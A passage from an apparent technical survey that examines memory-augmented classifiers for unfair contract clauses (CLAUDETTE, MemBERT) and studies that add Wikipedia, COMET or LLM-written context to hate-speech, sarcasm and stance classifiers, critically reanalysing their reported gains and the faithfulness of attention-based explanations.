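In most of the systems above, a separate program picks the passages for the classifier, but a memory-augmented classifier picks its own. It holds a collection of passages, called the memory, scores each one against the item, and learns this scoring together with the classification. Developers can then show users the highest-scoring passages as the reasons for a decision. Between 2019 and 2021, Federico Ruggeri, Francesca Lagioia, Marco Lippi, Paolo Torroni and others built such classifiers for unfair contract clauses, using the same text to support the decision and to explain it.

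Ruggeri and colleagues started from CLAUDETTE, a web tool that flagged potentially unfair clauses in terms of service but gave no reasons. In their journal article on memory networks, they argue that telling a consumer that a clause is a unilateral termination clause "with 98.8 percent confidence" is useful but incomplete. They think a specific reason, such as that the clause names no grounds for termination, makes a more compelling case.

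### The contracts and the lawyers' reasons

Over eighteen months, four legal experts collected and analysed the terms of service of 100 online companies. Of the 21,063 sentences, 2,346 (11.1%) contain a clause that the experts considered clearly or potentially unfair. Ruggeri and colleagues kept the five hardest of the project's eight categories of unfair clause and dropped the other three, which were easy to detect and nearly always had the same reason for being unfair.

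| Clause type | Unfair clauses | Contracts containing one | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 98 | 19 |
| Unilateral termination | 420 | 93 | 28 |
| Unilateral change | 344 | 97 | 7 |
| Content removal | 216 | 83 | 17 |
| Arbitration | 106 | 43 | 8 |

(The liability list has one identifier twice, and later papers count 18.)

The experts linked each unfair clause to one or more reasons. Liepiņa, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining potentially unfair clauses to the consumer with the CLAUDETTE tool*, give the example of a Goodreads clause that lets the company end a user's access without notice, for a breach of the agreement, for any other reason or for none. Its three linked reasons are termination for any reason, termination without notice, and termination for breach. The breach reason, like the termination reason quoted earlier, mostly restates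 the clause. The missing argument, which Liepiņa and colleagues give outside the memory, is that ending a service over an alleged breach is arguably unfair when the consumer gets no explanation and no review.

The experts also graded how unfair the clauses were. They rated a DeviantArt clause on closing inactive accounts as potentially unfair, and an Academia.edu clause that allows termination at any time without notice as clearly unfair. Each category has a separate classifier, which labels a sentence only as unfair or not, without distinguishing between these grades.

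### One pass through the memory

The computation has six steps, shown here with invented numbers and three of the termination reasons.

1. An encoder turns the clause into a vector q and each reason into a vector mᵢ. Let q be (2, 1).
2. The network computes a similarity s(q, mᵢ) between the clause and each reason. The example uses the dot product, as the first version of the system did. Later versions learn the similarity with a small neural network.
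3. It turns each similarity into an attention weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
4. It multiplies each reason's vector by its weight and adds up the results: c = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃.
5. It appends c to the clause vector.
6. A final layer turns the longer vector into a probability that the clause is unfair.

| Reason | Vector | Similarity | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
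| Termination for any reason | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Termination without notice | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Termination for a parole violation | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum c is (0.83, 0.68), so the final layer receives (2, 1, 0.83, 0.68). Suppose it multiplies these by 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5, adds them up and subtracts 1. The result is 0.17, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.54, so the label is "unfair". If c were (0, 0), the result would be −1 and the probability 0.27, so the label would be "fair", which means that the memory changes the decision in this example.

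Softmax weights add up to 1, so some reason would get a substantial weight even for a harmless sentence about opening hours. Sigmoid weights can all be near zero, or several can be high at once, which suits clauses like the one from Goodreads.

### Training the network to pick the lawyers' reason

Like most classifiers, the network learns by minimising cross-entropy, which for one clause is

L_CE = −ln(probability given to the right label)

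In the example, this loss is −ln 0.54 = 0.61 with the memory and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 without it. Training on this loss alone is called weak supervision. The network gets the list of reasons but no information on which reason belongs to which clause, so training favors attention to the correct reason only when that improves the predicted label.

Strong supervision adds the experts' links. For every pair of a linked reason m₊ and an unlinked reason m₋, the network pays a penalty unless the linked one has a clearly higher attention weight:

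L(m₊, m₋) = max(0, γ − w₊ + w₋)

The margin γ is 0.5 in these experiments. If the experts had linked the example clause only to "any reason", the pair with "without notice" would cost 0.5 − 0.88 + 0.73 = 0.35. The pair with "parole violation" would cost nothing, because that gap already exceeds 0.5. The strong-supervision loss L_SS averages these penalties over all pairs and clauses, and training minimises L_CE + L_SS. (The journal article also tunes a coefficient on the penalty for each category.)

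Fair clauses have no linked reasons, so the penalty does not teach the network to ignore the memory when a clause is fair. The links also contain more information than the labels, because they identify which of 28 kinds of termination clause the network is reading, while the label only marks the clause as unfair. A gain from strong supervision could therefore come from this finer labelling, even if the network does not use the wording of the reasons. A plain classifier that also learns to predict the reason's identifier would be a useful comparison, but none of these studies includes one.

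### First results on unfair clauses

Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, tried the idea on liability clauses only, with weak supervision. Two legal experts independently wrote the reasons, one producing 5 broad ones and the other 16 narrow ones, and the memory held all 21. The network read the memory six times, adding the extracted content to the clause vector after each pass. The later versions read it only once.

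The network's average F1 was 64.3, against 63.7 for CLAUDETTE's existing classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that draws a boundary between two classes. Liepiņa and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of better detection, but the lead is small and the network looks unstable. Its average precision of 68.4 and recall of 84.3 would give an F1 of about 75 if they held steady across the ten splits of the data. The lower reported average means that the balance between precision and recall varied a lot from split to split. The same calculation for the SVM gives 63.9, close to its reported 63.7.

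The most-used reason was also the broadest, the one about blanket phrases such as "to the fullest extent permissible by law".

The journal article extends the experiment to all five categories and adds strong supervision. Its other baselines are a CNN and an LSTM, neural networks that were common before BERT. In the table below, the middle columns show the F1 on unfair clauses, and the last two show the share of unfair clauses for which the network used the memory at all.

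| Clause type | SVM | CNN | LSTM | Memory, weak | Memory, strong | Use, weak | Use, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.326 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 52.6% | 87.2% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.498 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Liability | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 17.6% | 17.4% |
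| Termination | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.0% | 99.8% |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the reasons improve accuracy as well as providing explanations. The termination results make the claim about accuracy hard to accept. With weak supervision, the network used the memory for none of the unfair clauses and still beat all three baselines. With strong supervision, it used the memory for nearly all of them, and F1 rose by only 0.002. The content of the termination reasons probably didn't give the network its lead over the SVM.

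The evidence that the reasons help is stronger for arbitration, where the memory network beats the best baseline by 14 to 17 points. But the baselines differ from the network in other ways besides lacking the memory, and there is no comparison with the same network without it.

For picking the right reason, the article includes a baseline that ignores the clause and always gives the most common reason in its category. The table compares this baseline with the strongly supervised network's first choice, counting only clauses for which the network used the memory.

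| Clause type | Network's first choice correct | Most common reason correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 74.1% | 69.8% |
| Unilateral change | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Content removal | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Liability | 32.1% | 67.6% |
| Termination | 38.7% | 38.8% |

So printing the same sentence beside every liability warning would have been right about twice as often as the network's first choice. If any correct reason among those the network selects counts as a success, its score rises to 63.2% for termination and 83.5% for liability. For liability, though, it selected 59% of the memory on average, or more than ten reasons per clause. A list that long will usually contain a correct reason, but a consumer can't learn much about the clause from it.

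### Sampling from a large memory

In their second 2021 paper, Ruggeri and colleagues replaced the simple encoder with BERT or its smaller version, DistilBERT, and called the resulting models MemBERT and MemDistilBERT. They state that their main aim was to generate explanations rather than to improve classification.

Encoding hundreds of passages with BERT for every batch of training examples takes more computer memory than ordinary hardware has, and most of the passages are irrelevant to any given item. They therefore also tested versions that draw a small sample of the memory for each batch. Every slot i has an importance wᵢ, and its chance of selection is proportional to

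pᵢ = (wᵢ + ε)^α

where ε is a small constant that keeps every slot in play and α sets how strongly importance counts. They compared three ways of setting the chances:

- Uniform sampling gives every slot the same chance.
- Attention-based sampling sets wᵢ to the average attention that the slot received from the unfair clauses in the batch.
- Loss-gain sampling multiplies this attention by e^(loss without memory − loss with memory) for each clause before averaging.

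Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, the last factor is that probability with the memory divided by the same probability without it. In the worked example, the memory raised the probability of "unfair" from 0.27 to 0.54, so the factor is about 2. The "any reason" slot would get 0.88 × 2.02 = 1.78, and "parole violation" about 0.10. When the memory makes the right label less likely, the factor falls below 1 and the slots lose importance.

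However, the gain is for the sampled memory as a whole, and attention determines how it is divided among the slots. Even if "without notice" produced the entire gain in the example, "any reason" would still get more of the credit because it receives more attention.

A more serious limitation of all three methods, which the paper acknowledges, is that the chances are the same for every clause. At test time, a clause about unpaid bills gets reasons that were important on average in training, which may not include the one about unpaid bills.

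### MemBERT and MemDistilBERT on thirty contracts

To see how the models cope with little data, Ruggeri and colleagues used 30 of the 100 contracts, with between 45 unfair clauses (arbitration) and 161 (liability). The comparison is cleaner than in the journal article because plain BERT and DistilBERT serve as baselines for their own memory versions. Averaging the F1 scores of the five categories gives:

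| Encoder | No memory | All reasons, weak | All reasons, strong | 5 random reasons, weak | 5 random reasons, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.641 | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| BERT | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.610 |

Ruggeri and colleagues report that the differences in classification are not statistically significant, but they still say the reasons help in categories with few unfair clauses. For arbitration, F1 rose from 0.447 to 0.504 with DistilBERT and from 0.442 to 0.524 with BERT, both with strong supervision. The 45 arbitration clauses are divided among ten test splits, so each split has only four or five, and a single clause can change its F1 substantially.

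The columns with five random reasons serve as an unintended control with random knowledge. The termination memory holds 28 reasons, so any given reason has at most an 18% chance of being in a uniform sample of five. Yet MemBERT with weak supervision scored 0.723 on termination clauses both with all 28 reasons and with five random ones, and plain BERT with no memory scored 0.724. The random reasons still concerned termination, so this tests the choice of reason but not of topic. Random sampling lowered the average score only for MemDistilBERT with strong supervision, by three points.

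The more complex sampling methods hardly changed this. Averaged over both encoders and both kinds of supervision, F1 was 0.612 with either uniform or attention-based sampling and 0.615 with loss-gain sampling.

Strong supervision did change which reasons the model attended to. A reason counts as used here if its attention weight is above 0.5. For MemDistilBERT with the full memory, the figures are:

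| Clause type | Memory used, weak | Memory used, strong | First choice correct, weak | First choice correct, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 48.9% | 95.6% | 27.3% | 76.7% |
| Unilateral change | 40.4% | 100% | 25.0% | 80.9% |
| Content removal | 32.8% | 100% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Liability | 49.7% | 100% | 10.0% | 22.4% |
| Termination | 22.3% | 100% | 7.4% | 43.8% |

The columns on first choices again cover only clauses for which the model used the memory, so weak and strong supervision are hard to compare exactly. Strong supervision still clearly did better, and many of the differences are statistically significant. With strong supervision, the share of unfair clauses for which the model selected at least one correct reason rose from 19.8% to 85.1% for termination and from 41.6% to 91.9% for liability.

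This paper has no baseline that always gives the most common reason, but that baseline's figures from the full 100 contracts should be a fair guide. Compared with those figures, MemDistilBERT's first choices are somewhat better for arbitration and termination, slightly worse for unilateral change, and much worse for liability.

A Linden Lab clause that denies compensation when the company suspends an account illustrates the effect of strong supervision. Plain BERT missed the clause, but both versions of MemBERT detected it. The weakly supervised version selected 17 reasons, while the strongly supervised one selected four and ranked the experts' reason highest.

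### Claims and their evidence

Ruggeri and colleagues also tried the method on claim detection, where a classifier decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains a claim on a controversial topic. The memory held sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, 130 of them for one topic and 642 for four. Claims made up about 4% of the sentences. The models sampled ten pieces of evidence at a time. With uniform sampling, the F1 scores on claims were:

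| Model | 1 topic | 2 topics | 3 topics | 4 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.317 | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.451 |
| MemDistilBERT, weak | 0.311 | 0.457 | 0.454 | 0.453 |
| MemDistilBERT, strong | 0.341 | 0.442 | 0.444 | 0.436 |
| BERT | 0.246 | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.450 |
| MemBERT, weak | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| MemBERT, strong | 0.253 | 0.421 | 0.436 | 0.432 |

On average, MemDistilBERT scored a point or two higher than DistilBERT, while MemBERT did no better than BERT. Any gain is unlikely to come from matching a claim with its own evidence, because with four topics a given piece of evidence has at most a 1.6% chance of being among the ten sampled. Each piece also supports only one to five claims, so the models had few examples to learn from under strong supervision.

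Ruggeri and colleagues suggest another mechanism. The MemBERT models seem to focus on wording that conveys an opinion, such as "suggests", "concludes" and "asserts". This focus would help with any claim, regardless of its evidence. In the terms used earlier, that is closer to priming than to targeting.

The older memory network could hold all the evidence at once, but it did better with a sample. On one topic with strong supervision, its F1 was 0.205 with the full memory and 0.297 with ten random pieces of evidence. The full memory probably did worse because a weighted sum over 130 passages, nearly all irrelevant, contains more noise than information.

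The selected passages could be odd explanations. One claim was that gods are superfluous by Occam's razor, since natural theories already explain religious belief. The annotators had linked it to a passage on Freud's psychology of religion. Both MemBERT models detected the claim, but neither selected the Freud passage. The strongly supervised model's first choice was a statement of the Catholic doctrine that natural reason can know God's existence with certainty. A user looking for the claim's support would have been given a passage that opposes it.

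### Right without the reason

The clearest example in the MemBERT paper is the clause "You agree to resolve all disputes with us through arbitration." Plain DistilBERT classified it as fair, but both versions of MemDistilBERT classified it as unfair. The strongly supervised version selected only the experts' reason, that an arbitrator and not a court will decide. The weakly supervised version barely used the memory, so Ruggeri and colleagues describe its answer as a correct prediction with no explanation.

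They present the case as an argument for strong supervision, since only that version gives the user a reason. But one clause can't show whether that well-chosen reason played any part in the decision. If the other version can get the label right with hardly any help from the memory, the strongly supervised one might have done so too.

It is also unclear why the weakly supervised version succeeded where DistilBERT failed. With only 45 examples, retraining alone could change the prediction for a borderline clause. The memory may also have helped only during training. The same encoder processes clauses and reasons, so learning to represent eight sentences about arbitration may have improved how it represents arbitration clauses.

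### The evaluation with legal experts

The journal article announces an initial qualitative evaluation, with domain experts, of how well the reasons work as explanations, but it does not give the number of experts, the questions or any ratings. The only results it labels as qualitative are a table of two clauses. The preprint, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), *Memory networks for consumer protection*, has the same announcement and table.

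One of the two clauses is an Airbnb arbitration clause, for which the strongly supervised network selected exactly the experts' reason and the weakly supervised one selected nothing. The other clause lets a company remove features or stop providing the service. The strongly supervised network again matched the experts, while the weakly supervised one selected the correct reason along with seven others. These cases show that a strongly supervised network can match the experts' reasons, but two chosen examples don't show how often it does, or how a lawyer or consumer would judge the result. The MemBERT paper says that measuring interpretability directly would take human studies, which its authors did not have.

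The experts' contribution was therefore to write the reasons and link them to clauses. All the figures on correct reasons measure agreement with those links.

### What attention to a reason shows

When CLAUDETTE flags a clause, its updated web page lists the reasons the network used, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Liepiņa and colleagues say the score indicates how relevant the reason is to the text. A user could easily mistake it for a measure of how much the reason counted in the decision.

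If the final layer in the worked example instead multiplied its four inputs by 1, 0, 0 and 0 and subtracted 1, the result would be 2 − 1 = 1 and the probability of "unfair" would be 0.73, whatever the memory contained. Everything before the final layer would be unchanged, so the user would still get "any reason" with an attention weight of 0.88, although the decision would depend on the clause alone.

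Strong supervision does not ensure that the classifier uses the reason it cites. The penalty applies to the attention weights and is satisfied once the experts' reason leads by the margin, whatever the final layer does with the result. It therefore trains the network to give plausible explanations, but not necessarily faithful ones. Unfaithful explanations can arise more easily in the later networks. The 2019 version added the memory content to the clause vector, so the final layer had to process the two together. The later memory networks and the BERT versions keep the two side by side, so the final layer can learn to ignore one of them.

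Low attention is more informative than high attention. If every weight is close to zero, hardly any of the memory's content reaches the final layer, so the selected reasons cannot explain the label. But the MemBERT figures count a memory as "not used" whenever no weight exceeds 0.5. If 28 reasons each had a weight of 0.4, the memory would count as unused, even though their combined weight would equal that of about eleven reasons at full weight. Some memories counted as unused may therefore have influenced the label.

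Ruggeri and colleagues claim only that attention gives a plausible reconstruction of how the model decides, not necessarily a faithful one. They argue in the journal article that legal experts and consumers have less need for an account of the connections inside a network than for reasons they can discuss. That is reasonable, because a consumer who wants to challenge a termination clause needs a sound legal objection and may not care how the software found the clause. But the explanation then has to be judged as legal advice, mainly on whether the reason is correct. For liability clauses, always giving the most common reason did better than the network's first choice.

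Finding out why the network flagged the clause requires different evidence, such as tests that delete or replace the selected reason. The loss-gain sampler already does part of this by computing the probability of the right label with and without the memory for every training clause. Reporting the same two probabilities for test clauses would have shown how much the memory contributed to each decision.

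### Later work on the same clauses

Ruggeri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Unstructured Knowledge Integration in Natural Language Processing* (2022), continued the work of adding knowledge in plain text, on the view that models trained only on data still need prior knowledge when examples are few or biased. Most later work by others has used the contracts without the memory. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for large language models, asks the model which of the original eight categories a clause belongs to, if any. The label is then a coarse reason, though "unilateral termination" is much less specific than the experts' 28 reasons. Juttu and colleagues compared training methods, including full fine-tuning of encoders and, for larger models such as the legal model SaulLM, training only a small set of added weights. Their fine-tuned models had no memory of reasons to consult.

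Zero-shot models have brought back written knowledge, now as part of the prompt. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) uses a prompt that sets out the categories from the 1993 directive as a policy with three labels: substantively unfair, procedurally unfair and compliant. Liability limits and unilateral changes count as substantively unfair. Binding a user merely for browsing the site counts as procedurally unfair, a label that applies only when the first does not. The prompt combines each clause with the whole policy, which is early fusion, so a website has no separate attention weight for each rule to display.

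## Accuracy with and without the knowledge

Most studies of background knowledge run a classifier with and without the knowledge and compare the scores, which is a simpler test than the contract papers used. Much of this work concerns hate speech, sarcasm and stance (whether a text favours or opposes something), because readers often need outside facts to judge them. The results range from gains of ten points or more to losses of the same size, sometimes within one paper.

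### Wikipedia descriptions for hateful tweets

A tweet with the words "charlottesville was just the beginning" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that white supremacists rallied there in August 2017. Lin (2022), in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tried to supply such facts from Wikipedia. Lin used 12,143 tweets from Latent Hatred, a collection of posts by prominent American extremist groups. About 52% of the tweets were hateful, nearly all without openly hateful words.

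An entity linker found the names in each tweet, and the program added the first two sentences of each name's Wikipedia summary. Sentence-BERT, an encoder that turns a text into a single vector of 768 numbers, then processed the combined text. Only a small neural network on top of this vector learned from the labelled tweets. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Tweet only | Tweet and Wikipedia |
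|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not (macro-F1) | 65 | 75 |
| Six kinds of implicit hate (macro-F1) | 52 | 41 |
| – White grievance | 62 | 52 |
| – Threats | 56 | 43 |
| – Stereotypes | 55 | 44 |
| – Incitement | 52 | 45 |
| – Inferiority | 51 | 40 |
| – Irony | 33 | 20 |

Lin's explanation for the losses is that the kind of hate depends on what the writer implies, and facts about the people and places mentioned don't reveal that. A description of the Ku Klux Klan may still make the label "hateful" more likely, but it doesn't show whether the tweet is ironic or threatening. The encoder may also contribute to the losses, because it compresses the tweet and description into one vector, so a long description leaves less room for the tweet.

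To see which words mattered, Lin used LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by deleting words at random and weighting each word by how the output changes. For a Charlottesville tweet, the word "rally" from the description had a high weight. For a tweet about David Duke, a former Klan leader, the tweet's own hashtags supporting Donald Trump were already strong signals. Lin concludes that the descriptions play only a supporting role. This may still overstate their role, because "rally" would also get a high weight if the classifier reacted to the word wherever it occurs.

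Lin also corrected some of the linker's mistakes by hand. In one tweet, the linker had matched "Charlottesville" to the entry for the city, and the classifier had labelled the tweet a threat. When Lin replaced the entry with a description of the rally, the classifier correctly chose incitement. This is better evidence that the passage's content matters, because nothing else changed. But Lin made these corrections only for tweets that the classifier had got wrong, so they could not show whether correcting a passage ever turns a right decision into a wrong one.

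### Context written by a language model

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, repeated Lin's experiment and could not reproduce the gain. Wikipedia descriptions lowered macro-F1 on both tasks. They mainly blame the entity linker, which has trouble with uncapitalized names. It found something to link in only 44.7% of the posts. It also made wrong links, such as adding an explanation of trump cards to a tweet about Donald Trump's requests for foreign workers' visas. In a sample of 100 posts, 18 of its 79 links were wrong, and it missed another 28 names.

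The low coverage makes the original result harder to explain. If the linker also found names in only 45% of Lin's tweets, accuracy on those tweets would have had to rise by about 22 points to produce the ten-point overall rise, unless retraining improved the others too. However, Brook and Markov did not repeat the experiment exactly. They used a newer encoder and the full 21,480 tweets, of which 62% are harmless. Their classifier scored seven points higher than Lin's before they added anything, so there may have been less room for improvement from adding Wikipedia.

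Their own idea was to have Gemini 2.0 Flash write the context. It received each post and a request for background, with no mention of hate speech, and wrote about 78 tokens for an average post of 17. They tried several ways of joining the two, and also tested the method on 10,995 internet memes, half of them misogynous. The macro-F1 scores are averages of ten runs:

| Context | How it joins the post | Hateful tweet or not | Six kinds of hate | Misogynous meme or not |
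|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia descriptions | One text, one vector | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| ConceptNet | Two vectors side by side | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gemini | One text, one vector | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | Two vectors side by side | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemini | Context vector enters the encoder with the post | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Gemini | Gemini rewrites the post to include it | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
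| Gemini classifies the post itself | | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Late fusion, which keeps the two vectors apart, worked best, whereas early fusion did best in Yeste and Rosso's study of human values. This is probably because Yeste and Rosso trained their encoder, which could learn to treat item and passage differently. A fixed encoder can't learn this, and more than 80% of the combined text here is context.

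A fair comparison of knowledge sources joins each one to the post in the same way. With the two-vector method, ConceptNet came within a point of Gemini on the first task, so most of the three-point gain there didn't require text written for the individual post. When the task was to classify six kinds of hate, only the classifier with Gemini's context did better than the plain one.

The larger gains on memes are harder to attribute to background knowledge. Gemini wrote the context from the picture, while the plain classifier had only the meme's text and a one-sentence description of the image, so the context added information about the meme itself. Gemini alone also scored higher than any combination, so the small classifier may have been reproducing Gemini's classification of each meme. That is less likely for the tweets, where Gemini alone did worse than the plain classifier.

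### Commonsense for sarcasm

"I loved the movie so much that I left during the interval" is sarcastic because people stay for films they love. COMET, the model that completes commonsense triples, can supply this kind of inference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2021), in *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?*, therefore gave a DistilBERT classifier two COMET phrases per text, one for what the person wants and one for what happens to them. DistilBERT encoded the text and the phrases separately, and a graph network passed information between them before the final layers. They tried three variants, which differed in the direction of the flow. Accuracy, averaged over five random splits, was:

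| Texts | DistilBERT alone | With COMET, range of the variants |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 96.13% | 96.14–96.18% |
| Ironic tweets | 69.09% | 67.88–68.66% |
| Reddit comments | 67.95% | 67.35–67.54% |

The sarcastic headlines all came from the satirical site The Onion and the others from HuffPost. DistilBERT could nearly always tell them apart without background knowledge, so adding it could improve accuracy only slightly. There was room for improvement on the tweets and comments, but the knowledge did not raise accuracy there.

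To find the reason, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi blanked out parts of the input. Removing the text's vector changed the classifier's confidence by 28.0% on average, and removing the COMET vectors changed it by 1.4%. When they hid the text from the final layers and stopped it from influencing the COMET vectors, accuracy was 55%, on data where guessing gives 50%. So COMET's phrases contained little that could reveal sarcasm, which would explain why the classifier relied on them so little.

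COMET's inferences fit some texts better than others. For "final at 7am, I'm ready", it inferred that the person wants to go to bed and has to go to work, which captures the contrast. For a tweet about celebrating Christmas with a film about murder, it inferred that the person wants to have fun, which does not capture the joke.

Among the items that only the COMET version got wrong, between 65% and 97% were not sarcastic, depending on the dataset. The two researchers take this to mean that a literal remark has nothing for commonsense knowledge to explain, so the knowledge only distracts the classifier. But the figures would be the same if the classifier had become slightly more likely to label any remark sarcastic. It would help to know how many of the items that only the COMET version got right were sarcastic.

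Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Emotional Incongruity of Sarcasm by Commonsense Reasoning*, report much better results with a far more complex system. The system searches the web for the names in a statement, filters the results, and has GPT-4o write the relevant commonsense. It then links the words of the statement and the commonsense in a graph and looks for contradictions between paths through it. Accuracy was 80.1% on ironic tweets from the 2018 competition that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had also used, though with a different split. RoBERTa without added knowledge scored 70.2%, and an older BERT system with COMET scored 71.7%.

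One of the paper's own comparisons makes it doubtful that commonsense helps once it is good enough. When BLOOM, a language model with 3 billion parameters, replaced GPT-4o in writing the commonsense, accuracy on the tweets was still 78.5%, and it dropped by 1.0 to 1.9 points on the other four datasets. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the web search, which gives even a weak model good material. The result could equally mean that most of the lead comes from the graph network and its special training.

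They also report a severe drop when they removed the commonsense. That test is more relevant, but it removes more than the content, because the part of the network that looks for contradictions then has only the original statement to search. Pairing each statement with the commonsense written for a different one would have tested the content alone, since the network would still have had added text to search.

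### Wikipedia for stance

He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022), in *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, added the Wikipedia summary of the target, the person or issue on which a text takes a stance. For tweets, one encoder processed the tweet and the target's name, a second processed the summary, and a final layer received both vectors. For online comments, a single BERT model processed the comment, the target's name and the summary as one text. They also retuned the plain encoders that others had published, which most researchers neglect to do. The table gives average macro-F1 scores.

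| Test | Encoder as published | Same encoder, retuned | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on three politicians | 80.5 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Tweets on four pandemic topics | 79.4 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Training on one politician, testing on another | 63.0 | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| Comments on about 6,000 targets | 68.4 | 70.0 | 74.5 |

Retuning alone accounts for 1.6 of the 2.3 points that Wikipedia appears to add over the published scores on the politicians data, and for 3.6 of the 5.0 points on the pandemic data. On the comments data, retuning also raised plain BERT to 70.0, against 70.1 for a rival system that used a commonsense database, so that system's apparent benefit from knowledge disappeared.

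What remains in the first two rows can't come from the content of Wikipedia at all. He and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target, so every tweet about Biden came with the same summary. Write h(x) for the tweet's vector and v for the summary's. The final layer computes a score for each label:

scores = W₁h(x) + W₂v + b

W₁, W₂ and b are numbers learned in training. Since v never changes, W₂v + b is a constant for each label, and a classifier without Wikipedia can learn the same constant as its own b. The summary therefore can't help the classifier distinguish one tweet about Biden from another. The gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points must come from differences in how training went. The version with Wikipedia also had one more setting to tune, the number of layers to train in the second encoder, which gave it more chances of a good result.

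The third row needs similar caution. Most of its gain comes from two of the six pairs. With the summaries, a classifier trained on tweets about Trump went from 52.2 to 68.3 on tweets about Biden and from 53.0 to 64.4 on tweets about Sanders, while the other pairs gained between 0.5 and 3.6 points. He and colleagues suggest that tweets about Trump rarely mention the other two, so the summaries supply missing information. But replacing Trump's summary with Biden's changes the scores by the same amount for every tweet. With only two labels, favour and against, this is equivalent to moving the threshold between them. A better threshold can raise F1 considerably even if the classifier has learned nothing about Biden.

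The comments provide much stronger evidence because they come with thousands of different summaries, the words of comment and summary can interact, and the classifier has no additional encoder. Adding Wikipedia summaries raised the score by 5.2 points for targets that were absent from training and by 3.6 for targets with a few training examples. We would expect the larger gain for absent targets if the summaries supplied missing facts. He and colleagues mention targets such as "b-12", which BERT may not recognise as a vitamin. These gains don't necessarily carry over to larger models. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) found losses in most cases.

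### Comparisons from 2026

In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort comments by the help they need before checking them for hate. If a comment contains clues to a person, place or event, GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 explains the references, and a BERT classifier receives the explanation with the comment. On these comments, accuracy was 5 to 21 points higher than with a simpler BERT classifier and no explanation, across two English and two Chinese datasets. The same treatment lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points on comments whose meaning is obvious.

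The experiment doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because the version with explanations also used a different prompt template and went through several rounds of training on its own guesses for the test comments. Either change could produce that pattern of gains on some comments and losses on others, though the pattern also fits the idea that explanations help only where something needs explaining.

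Akter, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Zero-Shot Topic Classification*, tested 15 zero-shot models on eight datasets. The added text was a list of triples, which helped models with up to 4 billion parameters but did little for those above 27 billion and sometimes made them worse. Akter and colleagues suggest that large models already know the relevant relations. However, each model had extracted its triples from the document it was about to classify, so the triples restated that document and drew on no outside source. A small model can apparently gain from rereading a document in another form, and in an accuracy table this would look the same as a gain in knowledge.

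The two systems that write rules for similar labels can also be compared across model sizes. On the bank questions, definitions and rules raised the 3-billion-parameter Ministral from 61.2% to 73.4%, a gain of 12.3 points, while the somewhat stronger Qwen3.5-4B gained 8.7 points. Nearly half of Qwen's gain in Wu and colleagues' tests appeared when the system cut the list from 77 described labels to 15, so part of it probably comes from having fewer labels to choose from.

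Gupta and colleagues found a smaller difference between model sizes. With rules written by the much larger Qwen3-235B, models of 2 to 4 billion parameters gained 11.5 points on the shop's products, and models of 8 to 20 billion gained 11.1. Both gains include the benefit of a better list of candidate labels. Perhaps size matters less here because the rules describe how one shop sorts its goods, which even a large model can't work out from general knowledge. If so, large models would benefit more from local conventions than from encyclopedia facts.

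These studies leave the strongest models largely untested. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the definitions and rules, but Wu and colleagues tested it on the bank questions only without them.

### Flips behind an average

Flips that cancel out, like those of the invented classifier P, can also be counted in real studies. In a task with two labels, let r be the share of decisions that the knowledge repairs and s the share it spoils. Then:

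change in accuracy = r − s

flip rate = r + s

The number of repaired decisions, r, is half the sum of the number of changed decisions and the net change in correct ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that the versions with and without COMET agreed on 91.6% of the ironic tweets, so they differed on 8.4%, or about 80 of 958. Accuracy fell by the equivalent of 4 to 12 tweets, which means that adding COMET repaired about 34 to 38 decisions and spoiled 42 to 46. On the headlines, where accuracy stayed level, adding COMET changed only 0.5% of the decisions.

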